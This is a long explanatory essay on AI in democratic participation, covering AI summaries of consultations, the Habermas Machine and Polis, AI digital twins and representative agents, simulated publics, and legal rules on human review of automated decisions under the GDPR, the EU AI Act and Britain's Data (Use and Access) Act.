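Bowling Green used AI to sort what people wrote, which is the most common use. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examined 50 cases from 22 countries. Bertelsmann Stiftung's policy brief on the same cases, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), reports that 15 used AI to make sense of contributions, nine used chatbots to guide participants and eight used translation. Each of the other six uses, which include facilitating discussions, accounted for at most four cases. The researchers found the cases by desk research and warn that the results do not generalise, so the counts are only a rough guide to what governments do. According to the OECD, most uses were pilots or one-off projects, and local governments were the most active.

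Some of the savings are plausible and useful. Cambridge, England, roughly halved the time it needed to process written responses about new neighbourhood design rules. In 2021, Chile's Senate brought 514 people together online for three days, using software that divided speaking time among them and encouraged quiet participants to speak. Software that chairs a meeting this way leaves the arguments to the participants, and it fits the four principles better than software that writes a statement for them.

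The OECD also accepts that AI cannot repair the weak link between participation and decisions. In its survey of public trust, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. A government can ignore responses just as easily when there are many more of them and AI has summarized them well.

### What a summary leaves out

Language models are known to make the kind of error in Weinberg's example, where a neighbourhood's worries disappear under a bland heading. Enríquez and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' summaries systematically under-represented minority views and changed with the order in which the model received the comments. Two officials could therefore give the same model the same comments in a different order and send their minister different accounts of public opinion.

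Human review catches some mistakes more easily than others. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes Consult, a tool from the UK government's AI incubator that groups consultation responses by theme. A consultation with 30,000 responses can take 25 analysts three months, and the incubator estimates that Consult could save £20 million a year if used for every government consultation. In a test on Scottish responses about cosmetic procedures, it identified themes well and made the analysts faster, but it struggled to find themes that were missing. An analyst can easily check whether the comments under a heading belong there, but to notice a missing heading they have to know what is in the comments, which the tool is meant to save them from reading.

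Reading a random sample of comments would help. If 200 of 10,000 comments raise the same worry, an official who reads 300 at random can expect to see it about six times. If only five raise it, the official will probably miss it. Those five may come from the only people who live beside the proposed road, so a careful authority would also separately read comments from the people a decision affects most.

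The Habermas Machine represented minorities better than these summaries did, apparently because people could object to its drafts. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29 per cent of members. Tessler and colleagues estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. However, they obtained these weights by placing each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement, and a statement can be at the right point on that scale but still omit the reason that mattered most to someone.

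Results from groups of five also don't show what would happen in a city. To include 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing them into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then one for each set of ten table statements, and finally one for the ten that result. Suppose 50 residents, spread at random, share an unusual concern. About 60 tables would have nobody who held it, and about 30 would have just one such person, whose point could be dropped in any of the three rounds. Residents could at least inspect the statements at every level and find out where the concern disappeared.

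### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

Deliberative democrats want citizens to answer one another, but participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure give their reasons to software. A participant who thinks that 16-year-olds are too easily led may see that argument in the next draft, but never learns who disagreed and never has to reply to them. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the related argument that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

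The experiments lend this objection some support. People converged when they worked on a common text, but not when they read their neighbours' opinions. The text may have presented the arguments better, or people may have moved because it offered a reasonable-sounding middle position, which would make their agreement less impressive. In a separate experiment, groups preferred revised statements that drew on their criticisms to ones that ignored them, so participants did influence the text, even if they never answered one another.

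The philosophical dispute is partly about what the machine should aim for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want people to organise deliberation around consensus, so a system that searches for the most widely endorsed statement has the wrong goal. Tessler and colleagues have a fairly good reply, which is that a mediator can also write "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and leave Y for a debate or a vote. Even Mouffe might accept a machine that made the disagreement clearer, though its designers would have to stop rewarding it only for endorsement.

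Enríquez and colleagues take a stricter view. They favour AI that discovers agreement among positions people have already stated, and worry that AI that generates statements of consensus may replace deliberation. By that standard, Polis is acceptable and the Habermas Machine is doubtful. But discovering agreement does not guarantee that people exchange reasons either. Someone who clicked "agree" 130 times in Bowling Green learned what other residents wanted but seldom learned their reasons.

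A better design uses each tool for what it does well. Austria's citizens' assembly on climate debated its recommendations in 2022, and about 6,000 other people then responded to the first draft through Polis. The members could give reasons for their recommendations, and the wider public could object before the text was final. Most people still take no part in a process like this. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the remaining limit is human attention, since participants must read, write and come back even with an AI mediator. Its solution is to have AI agents deliberate on users' behalf, which changes what it means to take part.

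### Who sets up the mediator

Before participants write their opinions, someone has chosen the question, the model and its training data, the rule for counting votes and the point at which discussion stops. These choices can change the outcome even if no one alters what participants write. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could maximise either the group's average satisfaction or the satisfaction of its most dissatisfied member, and these aims can favour different statements. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Its errors would then count against them in every simulated election, and even an honest operator might not notice.

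Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the rankings that the model predicted for them and letting them correct mistakes. They also suggest using a second AI system to criticise statements that cover too many opinions for a person to check. The first suggestion is better for self-government, because participants have the final say on what their own opinions mean. The second could find many errors, but citizens would then have to trust two systems. Publishing the code, as Polis does, lets outsiders verify the method, but they can't tell from the code whether the operator left out some of the comments.

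In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) consider binding votes in which people submit far more arguments than anyone can read, so software has to choose which ones each voter sees. They argue that a model is unsuitable for this if nobody can reconstruct its choices, however good those choices are, just as an accurate vote count would be unacceptable if nobody could audit it. They propose instead a published rule that selects arguments using public evidence of how many people endorse each one and which ones participants have linked as rebutting or reinforcing others.

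They set seven criteria for the rule. It must always give the same result from the same evidence, use only evidence that participants can obtain, ignore who wrote an argument, and not try to interpret the text. Anyone must be able to reproduce the result and contest it, and each voter must be able to adjust the weights. A voter who suspects bias could then recompute the list and point to a wrong input or a rule they think is unfair.

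Syed and colleagues tested their rule in about 17,000 simulated runs. The arguments it selected covered a share of the reasons in circulation only 3.5 percentage points below the most that any method could have achieved, a small loss for a procedure citizens can check. But when every simulated participant gave proper reasons, a random selection covered just as many. The rule did better than random selection when many submissions contained no reasons, and it was better at putting a wide range of reasons near the top of the list. When organised groups flooded the debate with similar arguments, the rule's coverage fell from 81 per cent to 34, or to 44 with a version that adjusted for the number of authors. Real voters may behave differently from simulated ones, but the result for random selection is encouraging for a town with little money, because a lottery is easy for anyone to understand.

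Such a rule can replace a model that ranks arguments, but not one that translates them or writes a compromise. Syed and colleagues would let a language model label the reasons in an argument when its author submits it, so that the author can correct the labels before voters rely on them. Participants in the Habermas Machine could correct their own predicted rankings in the same way, and its count by the Schulze method is already easy to check once the rankings are public. The model's drafting would remain opaque, but group members could add their own statements to the ballot, so that the machine's compromise would have to beat at least one written by a person.

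## The view that AI should represent citizens who cannot take part

Most people never take part in public discussions, even with an AI mediator to help. Some researchers therefore propose AI representatives, also called digital twins, which state opinions or vote on behalf of people who are absent. They point out that citizens already delegate nearly everything to politicians they barely control. Every few years, a voter chooses between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, so if she likes one party's tax plans and another's school plans, she must give up one of them. The winners then vote on hundreds of bills without asking her. A personal agent could represent her on each bill, and she could correct it whenever she liked.

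### A twin for every voter

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, calls this idea augmented democracy. His TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, starts with low turnout: a median of 67 per cent in presidential elections over 30 years, 42 per cent in elections to the European Parliament, and 24 per cent in one election for mayor of New York. Online voting has not solved the problem. According to his FAQ, *Augmented Democracy*, Madrid let residents decide how to spend about €30 million in one round, but few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senate has asked citizens simple questions about bills for over a decade, but each bill attracts only a few thousand votes. He concludes that another website will not help because people lack time and attention.

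A twin would predict how its owner would vote on each bill before parliament. It would learn from questionnaires, the owner's corrections and, if the owner agreed, data such as reading habits and purchases. Owners would choose the prediction algorithm from an open market and could switch at any time. Hidalgo wants the first experiments to be unofficial and non-binding. A newspaper might publish how a "congress of avatars" would have voted, and readers could argue about why the real congress voted differently.

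He also notes that if every twin copied the vote of its owner's member of congress, the result would be exactly today's democracy. The vote count would be the same, but a member of congress can also amend the bill, question witnesses and defend the vote to constituents, and the twins would have nothing to copy if nobody did that work.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes that each citizen's agent cast a binding vote on every piece of legislation. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and when to step in. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer who knows the subject better than the client but works for the client's interests. Lavi admits that someone could quickly manipulate millions of agents through the online sources they rely on, and that leaders would have to set up a system that removes their own power. The paper is less convincing on privacy. Lavi suggests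 that people now care less about political anonymity and may not need it once power is widely distributed. But the secret ballot also protects voters from employers and relatives, who could demand to see an agent's instructions.

AI representatives may be safer to try first in companies than in parliaments. Managers of mutual funds vote on behalf of huge numbers of small investors. When the fund company Vanguard let some investors choose a voting policy, only 2 per cent of those eligible did. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that a language model estimate how likely each investor is to support a proposal. The fund would then add up these probabilities, weighted by the size of each investment. Later models might predict how investors would vote if they had far more time and knowledge. Fulay and colleagues concede that their method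 mostly aggregates views and may lead investors to disengage further.

### The same outcome without the citizen

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that an agent representing someone should bring about the collective outcome that the person's own participation would have produced. Suppose five people are writing a joint statement on a wealth tax and one has to leave. Her agent represents her well if the group's final statement is worth as much to its members as the one they would have written with her.

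More exactly, let Q be a function that scores an outcome for each participant. Because people and models do not always behave the same way twice, the definition uses Q's expected value:

*error = the largest difference between expected Q with the real person and expected Q with the agent*

"Largest" means the worst case across all the decision procedures and scoring functions considered. An agent with zero error is a perfect representative.

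Jarrett and colleagues prefer this to demanding an exact copy of the person, which would reproduce spelling mistakes and turns of phrase that don't affect the result. Judging an agent only by how closely each remark resembles the person's is also too lenient in one respect, because small errors can grow during a discussion.

But the definition has a weakness for elections. One vote almost never changes a national result, so an agent that always voted "no" would nearly always leave the outcome unchanged. Replacing every voter at once would reveal this error, but it would not detect two agents that swapped their owners' votes, because the total would still be correct. To catch such errors, the test must include procedures in which a single person's contribution is decisive.

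To test the idea, the researchers used records from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five through an AI mediator. They trained language models to write the criticisms that participants would have made of the mediator's draft. When trained agents replaced one member or the whole group, the final statements scored about as well as those based on the real criticisms, while untrained models did clearly worse. However, these scores were another model's estimates rather than participants' ratings. People had also written their own opinions first, so the agents replaced them only in the last step. The mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so what any single agent wrote mattered less. Jarrett and colleagues intend such agents for simulations and do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

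### How well a model can predict one person

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website showed volunteers pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used these choices to build and test digital twins. Gudiño-Rosero described each participant to a language model by age, sex, education, location and political leaning, trained the model on half the participants, and had it predict the choices of the other half. The best of six models was right 76.7 per cent of the time, and three others about 70 per cent.

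Guessing would get half of the choices right. The thesis also tests the models against a more demanding baseline, the bundle rule, which assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that was not his, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model at least 80 per cent. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models were right in 65 to 77 per cent of these cases. Their predictions evidently reflected preferences that party loyalty does not explain.

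The main test gave the models none of a person's own choices, though, so they had not learned about individuals. A "twin" of a 26-year-old left-wing graduate in Rio was a prediction about people like him. Some models' predictions also changed in more than 30% of cases when the two proposals swapped places. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

Agents built with more information about a person can predict that person's answers more accurately. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises a study that built agents from long interviews and divided each agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 per cent of her answers and the agent matches 68 per cent, the agent scores 0.85. The interview-based agents scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for agents given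 only demographic facts.

A larger test by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, was less encouraging. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the person with the model's imitation, or "twin", in 19 new studies. They measured how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83 out of 1. They also measured correlation, which shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

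| What the model had | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

A closeness of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that knew nothing about the person did almost as well. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes from personality questionnaires that a low average error is no evidence that a model has captured an individual. This may not matter to pollsters, who mostly want averages, but a citizen needs her own agent because she differs from other people of her age and politics.

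### Agents that discuss AI policy

Other researchers have asked people what it is like to have such an agent. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans help divide budgets among priorities in AI policy, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person took part in three ways. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

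Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single system. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ratings above, agents closed only a little over half the gap. Participants in the direct discussion were also talking to machines. When the researchers asked participants to compare having an agent with a discussion among people, they were evenly split.

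The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. Agents moved the budget closer to their owners' wishes if the owners told them to write at length, cooperate less or state exact figures. Among the models, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. In the study with real people, participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more. Everyone would therefore have a reason to tell their agent to talk a lot and concede little, which would be bad for the discussion. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing limits on how much each agent can say, which would remove part of the advantage. Owners may also be strategic about what they tell their agents in the first place, a problem that *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses with game theory.

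### A website where agents deliberate

*Habermolt* reports on a public website of the same name, which had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents by May 2026. It works as follows:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes, called its memory, which it uses for every topic.
2. At intervals the user chooses, the agent checks the open deliberations and joins those its notes seem to cover. It writes an opinion without consulting the user. Users can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews them on that topic first.
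3. Agents can propose statements for the whole group. Each agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method determines the winner.
4. When an agent adds a statement later, the software puts it in the middle of every earlier ranking until the other agents next check in.
5. Users can edit the notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the site recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user one recent action that may have misrepresented them.

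In the fourth step, a user's ballot can briefly include a position on a statement that neither the user nor the agent has seen.

The agents' opinions were rather alike. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and calculated how similar the texts in each deliberation were, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and those from agents that users ran outside the site were just as alike. Most likely, where the notes contained little about the subject, the agents wrote what language models usually write about it.

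This evidence is suggestive, but only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 that agents wrote alone. People who completed an interview may already have had stronger or more unusual views. Similarity is also an indirect measure, since users who agree should have similar opinions and a distinctive opinion can misrepresent the user. The researchers would have learned more by showing users the opinions and asking whether they held them.

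Of the 91 *Habermolt* users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have checked what their agents submitted. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately, which supports the idea that the users were satisfied. But those participants were asked for their reactions as part of an experiment, while *Habermolt* is meant for people who are busy with other things. *Habermolt*'s users were also few and had chosen to try an experimental site, so their behavior is weak evidence about the general public.

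Correcting the notes changes only what the agent writes later, and its old opinions on similar topics remain until the user finds and edits each one. The more an agent does for its user, the more the user has to check. This is a problem for the view that agents are better than politicians because their owners can correct them at any time. Elections at least remind voters, on a fixed date, to judge their politicians.

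The winning statements were also vague. Two language models judged ten ways of producing a group statement across ten deliberations. They rated the site's own method the most representative, but gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Agents agreed most readily on statements that did not specify who should do what.

### Is a predicted vote a vote?

Even a twin that predicted a citizen's vote perfectly would face an objection of principle. A perfect exit poll would also give the right result, but people would not accept it in place of the election. When a citizen votes, she commits herself to a choice and takes a share of responsibility for it. She can also choose not to vote. A correct prediction of her vote is only a fact about her and does not commit her to anything.

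Defenders of this view can compare it to proxy voting. In Britain, a voter who will be away can appoint someone to vote for her, and the law treats the vote as hers because she chose the proxy and can say how to cast it. An agent that she has instructed on a particular bill is in much the same position. The comparison is weaker for an agent that infers her view on a bill she has never heard of. Members of parliament also vote on such bills with only a general mandate, but they have to explain themselves and can lose their seats. An agent faces no such penalty, so its owner would have to answer for its votes, which is fair only if she can realistically keep track of them.

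Deliberation also changes people's minds, as it did on prisons in the online British assembly that used the Habermas Machine. Twins built from the opinions members held the day before would have missed the change. Fulay and colleagues hope that models will learn to predict what people would think after studying an issue, but say it is an open question whether models can reproduce group deliberation. Even if they can, Lafont's objection about the reasons owed to opponents still applies.

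Early evidence suggests that AI twins predict changes of mind poorly. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, built simple twins of 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and had a chance to change their own. With 11 of the 12 models tested, the twins moved towards the others' opinions more than the real people did, and they only weakly predicted who would change their mind. These twins had only demographic and personality data, and twins with more detailed data might do better. Researchers could test this by building such twins of a citizens' assembly's members before it meets and comparing the predictions with the members' final views.

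People may still change their views when an agent represents them. In the budget experiment, participants changed their preferred allocation by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke themselves. The difference is small, but some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency, which the experiment could not measure because no group simply answered twice.

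Errors that are more common for some groups than others are a more practical danger. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. Suppose that 480 left-wing citizens support a bill and 520 conservatives oppose it. If the twins predict 75 per cent of each group correctly, they vote 490 to 510 and the bill still fails. If they predict 80 per cent of the left-wing citizens and 70 per cent of the conservatives correctly, their average accuracy is almost the same, but they vote 540 to 460 and the bill passes.

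### When the alternative is silence

The best reply to all of this is that most people now have no say on most decisions. A carer who works nights will not attend the council's meeting, and an agent that is right about her views three times out of four may be better than no representation at all. The people who do attend are seldom typical of everyone else, so ordinary participation also represents some people less accurately than others. Brennan's demand for realistic comparisons is fair here too.

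Gudiño-Rosero's study offers some support for this. The choices of a random 5 per cent of the Brazilian participants accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the full group. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75 per cent. But the 5 per cent sample was only 13 of 267 people, and a government can usually ask more than that. With a quarter of the participants, the predictions added 7 to 10 percentage points. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer from their twins estimated public opinion about as accurately as the average from ten real people. A council that wants to know what carers think would therefore do better to telephone a few dozen of them.

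The reply is stronger when there are too many decisions for surveys, or when each takes hours to explain. Anthis and colleagues also suggest using agents in discussions that depend on confidential company or government information. In these cases, officials could look into a concern raised by an agent that they might otherwise miss, without treating the agent's opinion as a vote. The agents would do harm if officials cited them as proof that they had consulted carers, and then stopped trying to reach any.

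### Simulated publics

A government could also bypass the owners and consult a simulation of people, none of whom had authorised it. Such a simulation might be wrong about particular groups even if its overall numbers were right. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) notes that matching totals does not show that relationships within subgroups are right.

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) worry about accurate simulations as well as inaccurate ones. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services for them or deport as many of them as possible. Accuracy is also hard to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies a government did not adopt. And a simulation can make a dispute over values look like a technical question.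 Legislators who cannot examine its assumptions may then let it replace their judgement.

They set three preconditions for simulating marginalised groups. First, officials should not treat the simulations as neutral findings, because the historical data may reflect past discrimination. Second, officials should not simulate people without their participation. They should let them help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, check the results against their own experience, and formally contest the interpretation. Third, there must be accountability: the public record should name who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice, someone independent should validate it, and people it harms should have a way to challenge its use.

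Meeting these conditions could cost as much as an ordinary consultation, which would remove much of the reason to simulate. The conditions still seem right for decisions about who gets housing or who must leave the country, and Luo and colleagues intend them for consequential decisions. They would be excessive for lower-stakes uses, such as testing whether a consultation website confuses people. Designers could still use agents to find faults in a new procedure cheaply before trying it on the public, which is close to what Jarrett and colleagues intended. Jarrett and colleagues insist that anyone who improves a procedure this way must then evaluate it with real people.

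## The view that people must keep the final say: models of human control

Governments that hand decisions to software usually promise that people will stay in control. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and others have endorsed some right to have a human review an algorithm's important decisions and make the final choice. These promises rest on the view that software may rank, predict, draft and even decide, as long as identifiable people can direct it, overrule it and answer for what it does.

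This is less than deliberative democrats ask for, but it has a respectable precedent. A minister answers for thousands of letters she has never read, because she can instruct the officials who write them, reverse their decisions and discipline those who ignore her. On this view, software can be supervised in the same way. But officials can notice when an instruction makes no sense in a particular case, and they can lose their jobs if they carry it out badly. Nobody can discipline a program, so the people above it have to do more of the checking themselves.

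The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives two reasons for keeping a person in the loop. A person can spot a mistake, for example when a credit system rejects an adult because someone mistyped her age. A person can also bear the consequences of mistakes, and so has a motive to prevent them. An arrangement can easily provide one without the other. For example, an official who must sign 300 refusals a day can be blamed for all of them but has little chance of noticing which are wrong. The view is plausible only if the people who answer for a system also have the time, information and authority to change what it does.

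### Four models

People can control a system in at least four ways, which differ in who acts, when and with what power.

| Model | Who acts | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case approval | An official | Before each decision takes effect | To approve, change or refuse it |
| Supervision | Someone responsible for the whole system | While it runs | To override results and stop the system |
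| Human hearing | The affected person, and an official who must listen | After the decision | The person can demand a hearing, and the official can change the result |
| Public authorisation | The public, or delegates such as councillors or a citizens' jury | Before the system starts, and again at intervals | To set its aims, and to renew or withdraw permission |

Each model reveals different faults. An official who approves housing offers one at a time may see that a file omits a child's illness. She is unlikely to see that offers to disabled applicants have halved since the last software update, but a supervisor with monthly figures would notice at once. A hearing brings out facts that only the applicant knows, but the applicant has to ask for it. Public authorisation is the only model in which anyone is supposed to ask whether the system has the right aim.

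The law is much more developed for the first three than for the fourth, because lawmakers have mostly wanted to protect individuals from particular decisions.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) carried over the rule from the 1995 directive that Danaher discussed. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must normally be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore requires case approval by default, and normally a human hearing where an exception applies.

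The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have software produce a score and an employee sign whatever follows from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to OQ, the woman who brought the case, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

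The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

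The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information required for Article 22 decisions, and the bank could not supply it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply with it even if nobody complains. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to assess whether national law contained a valid exception.

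The ruling makes it harder to disguise automation, but it depends heavily on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of the court's finding about how banks behaved. If a bank refused 60 per cent of low scorers after looking at their accounts, the result might be different. Agreement between officials and software is also ambiguous. A housing commission that follows the ranking 98 times out of 100 may have stopped thinking, or the ranking may be good. The court did not have to choose between these explanations, because it looked at how much the score influenced the outcome.

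Under the ruling, a household ranked sixth in Paris could argue that the ranking was itself the decision, because the commission never sees its file. The city could reply that the household has lost only one chance and remains on the list for the next flat, or that French law authorises the points. The first reply would become weaker with every flat for which the household came sixth.

### Supervising a system while it runs

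The EU's AI Act of 2024 focuses more on supervision. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt.

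Article 26 applies to whoever uses the system, such as a city's housing department. The department must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell people that it uses the system to make decisions about them or help make them. The authority requirement is important because a junior employee has little authority to stop the system, even with a button to do so, if they would have to explain a week of delays to an angry manager.

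Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must identify who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. This is the closest the Act comes to public authorisation, but it falls well short, because officials write the assessment and notify a regulator without having to consult the people affected or hold a vote.

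None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for such systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The new date, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that introduced a model this winter and did not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than three years before the Act required anyone to supervise it. The legislators' reasons, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. They also made the Article 27 assessment easier by letting authorities reuse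 parts of the assessment they already carry out under data protection law.

The Act also has a gap that matters for housing. It defines AI as software that infers how to produce its results, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. A points grid like the one in Paris is probably not AI in this sense, so the Act would not require anyone to oversee it, however much depends on the result. The GDPR does cover such a grid, since Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind. Regulating simple rules more lightly makes some sense because people can read them, but those rules can still be unjust.

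### Britain allows more and adds safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on this took full effect on 5 February 2026, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone. It must tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Britain has therefore dropped the requirement for case approval for most decisions but kept the human hearing.

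Even stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including health data. Unless the person has explicitly consented, a fully automated decision that uses such data must be required or authorised by law, or necessary for a contract, and there must also be a substantial public interest in using the data. Cardiff's proposal to move families up the list if overcrowding damages their health would involve such data. The city would have to meet these conditions to let software make those decisions alone, but it could automate a list based only on waiting time much more freely.

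The new law treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". This is a better test than asking whether a person was present. *What is ADM* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts arriving patients by urgency. If staff simply follow the categories, the hospital is making automated decisions about patients, even though doctors will treat them all. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who carefully weighs the successful job candidate's file but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score, and so is meaningfully involved only in the first decision.

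The Act, however, lets ministers make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare whether human involvement in certain cases counts as meaningful. A government under pressure to cut costs could declare that a quick glance is enough. The Act already uses a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a process is not entirely automated if a human merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision.

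The two systems differ less in practice than their starting points suggest. An EU country can pass a law authorising automated housing decisions, so long as it includes suitable safeguards, and applicants there would then have much the same rights as in Britain. But someone would first have to propose that law and defend it in parliament, which gives the EU system a democratic advantage that has little to do with data protection.

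### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In an analysis published in 2020, he considers four possible justifications for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* calls his analysis the most significant and systematic study of these justifications.

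One argument for requiring a human decision is accuracy, but people are often less accurate than software, as the bail study suggests. Another is that individuals have an interest in taking part and in receiving reasons. They do, but many human officials decide from a form and reply with a standard letter, and an automated system could at least let applicants check their data first. A third argument is that machines don't treat people as individuals. But an official with five minutes per file also relies on types, and may have fewer facts about the applicant than the software has. Finally, automated decisions can harm people other than those they are about. For example, a policing model might send patrols to one neighbourhood so often that everyone who lives there suffers. That is a reason to regulate the model, but letting each suspect ask for a human decision would not help the neighbours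 much.

Huq would base the limits of automation on what predictive tools can and cannot do. Where they work, he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, if it gives a group of people a 20 per cent risk of missing a court date, about 20 per cent of them miss it.

Individual appeals can even make a system worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay that defends the same position, gives a hypothetical case in which most complaints about school grades come from wealthy parents whose children rightly received low ones. Suppose that software grades 1,000 pupils and gets 100 wrong. Fifty families appeal, but only ten of their children's grades are wrong. The teachers who hear the appeals correct those ten, but are also persuaded to raise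 20 of the 40 grades that were right. This leaves 110 wrong grades, and the new errors all favour families who appealed. The essay recommends reviewing the tool's overall performance instead of relying on individual cases.

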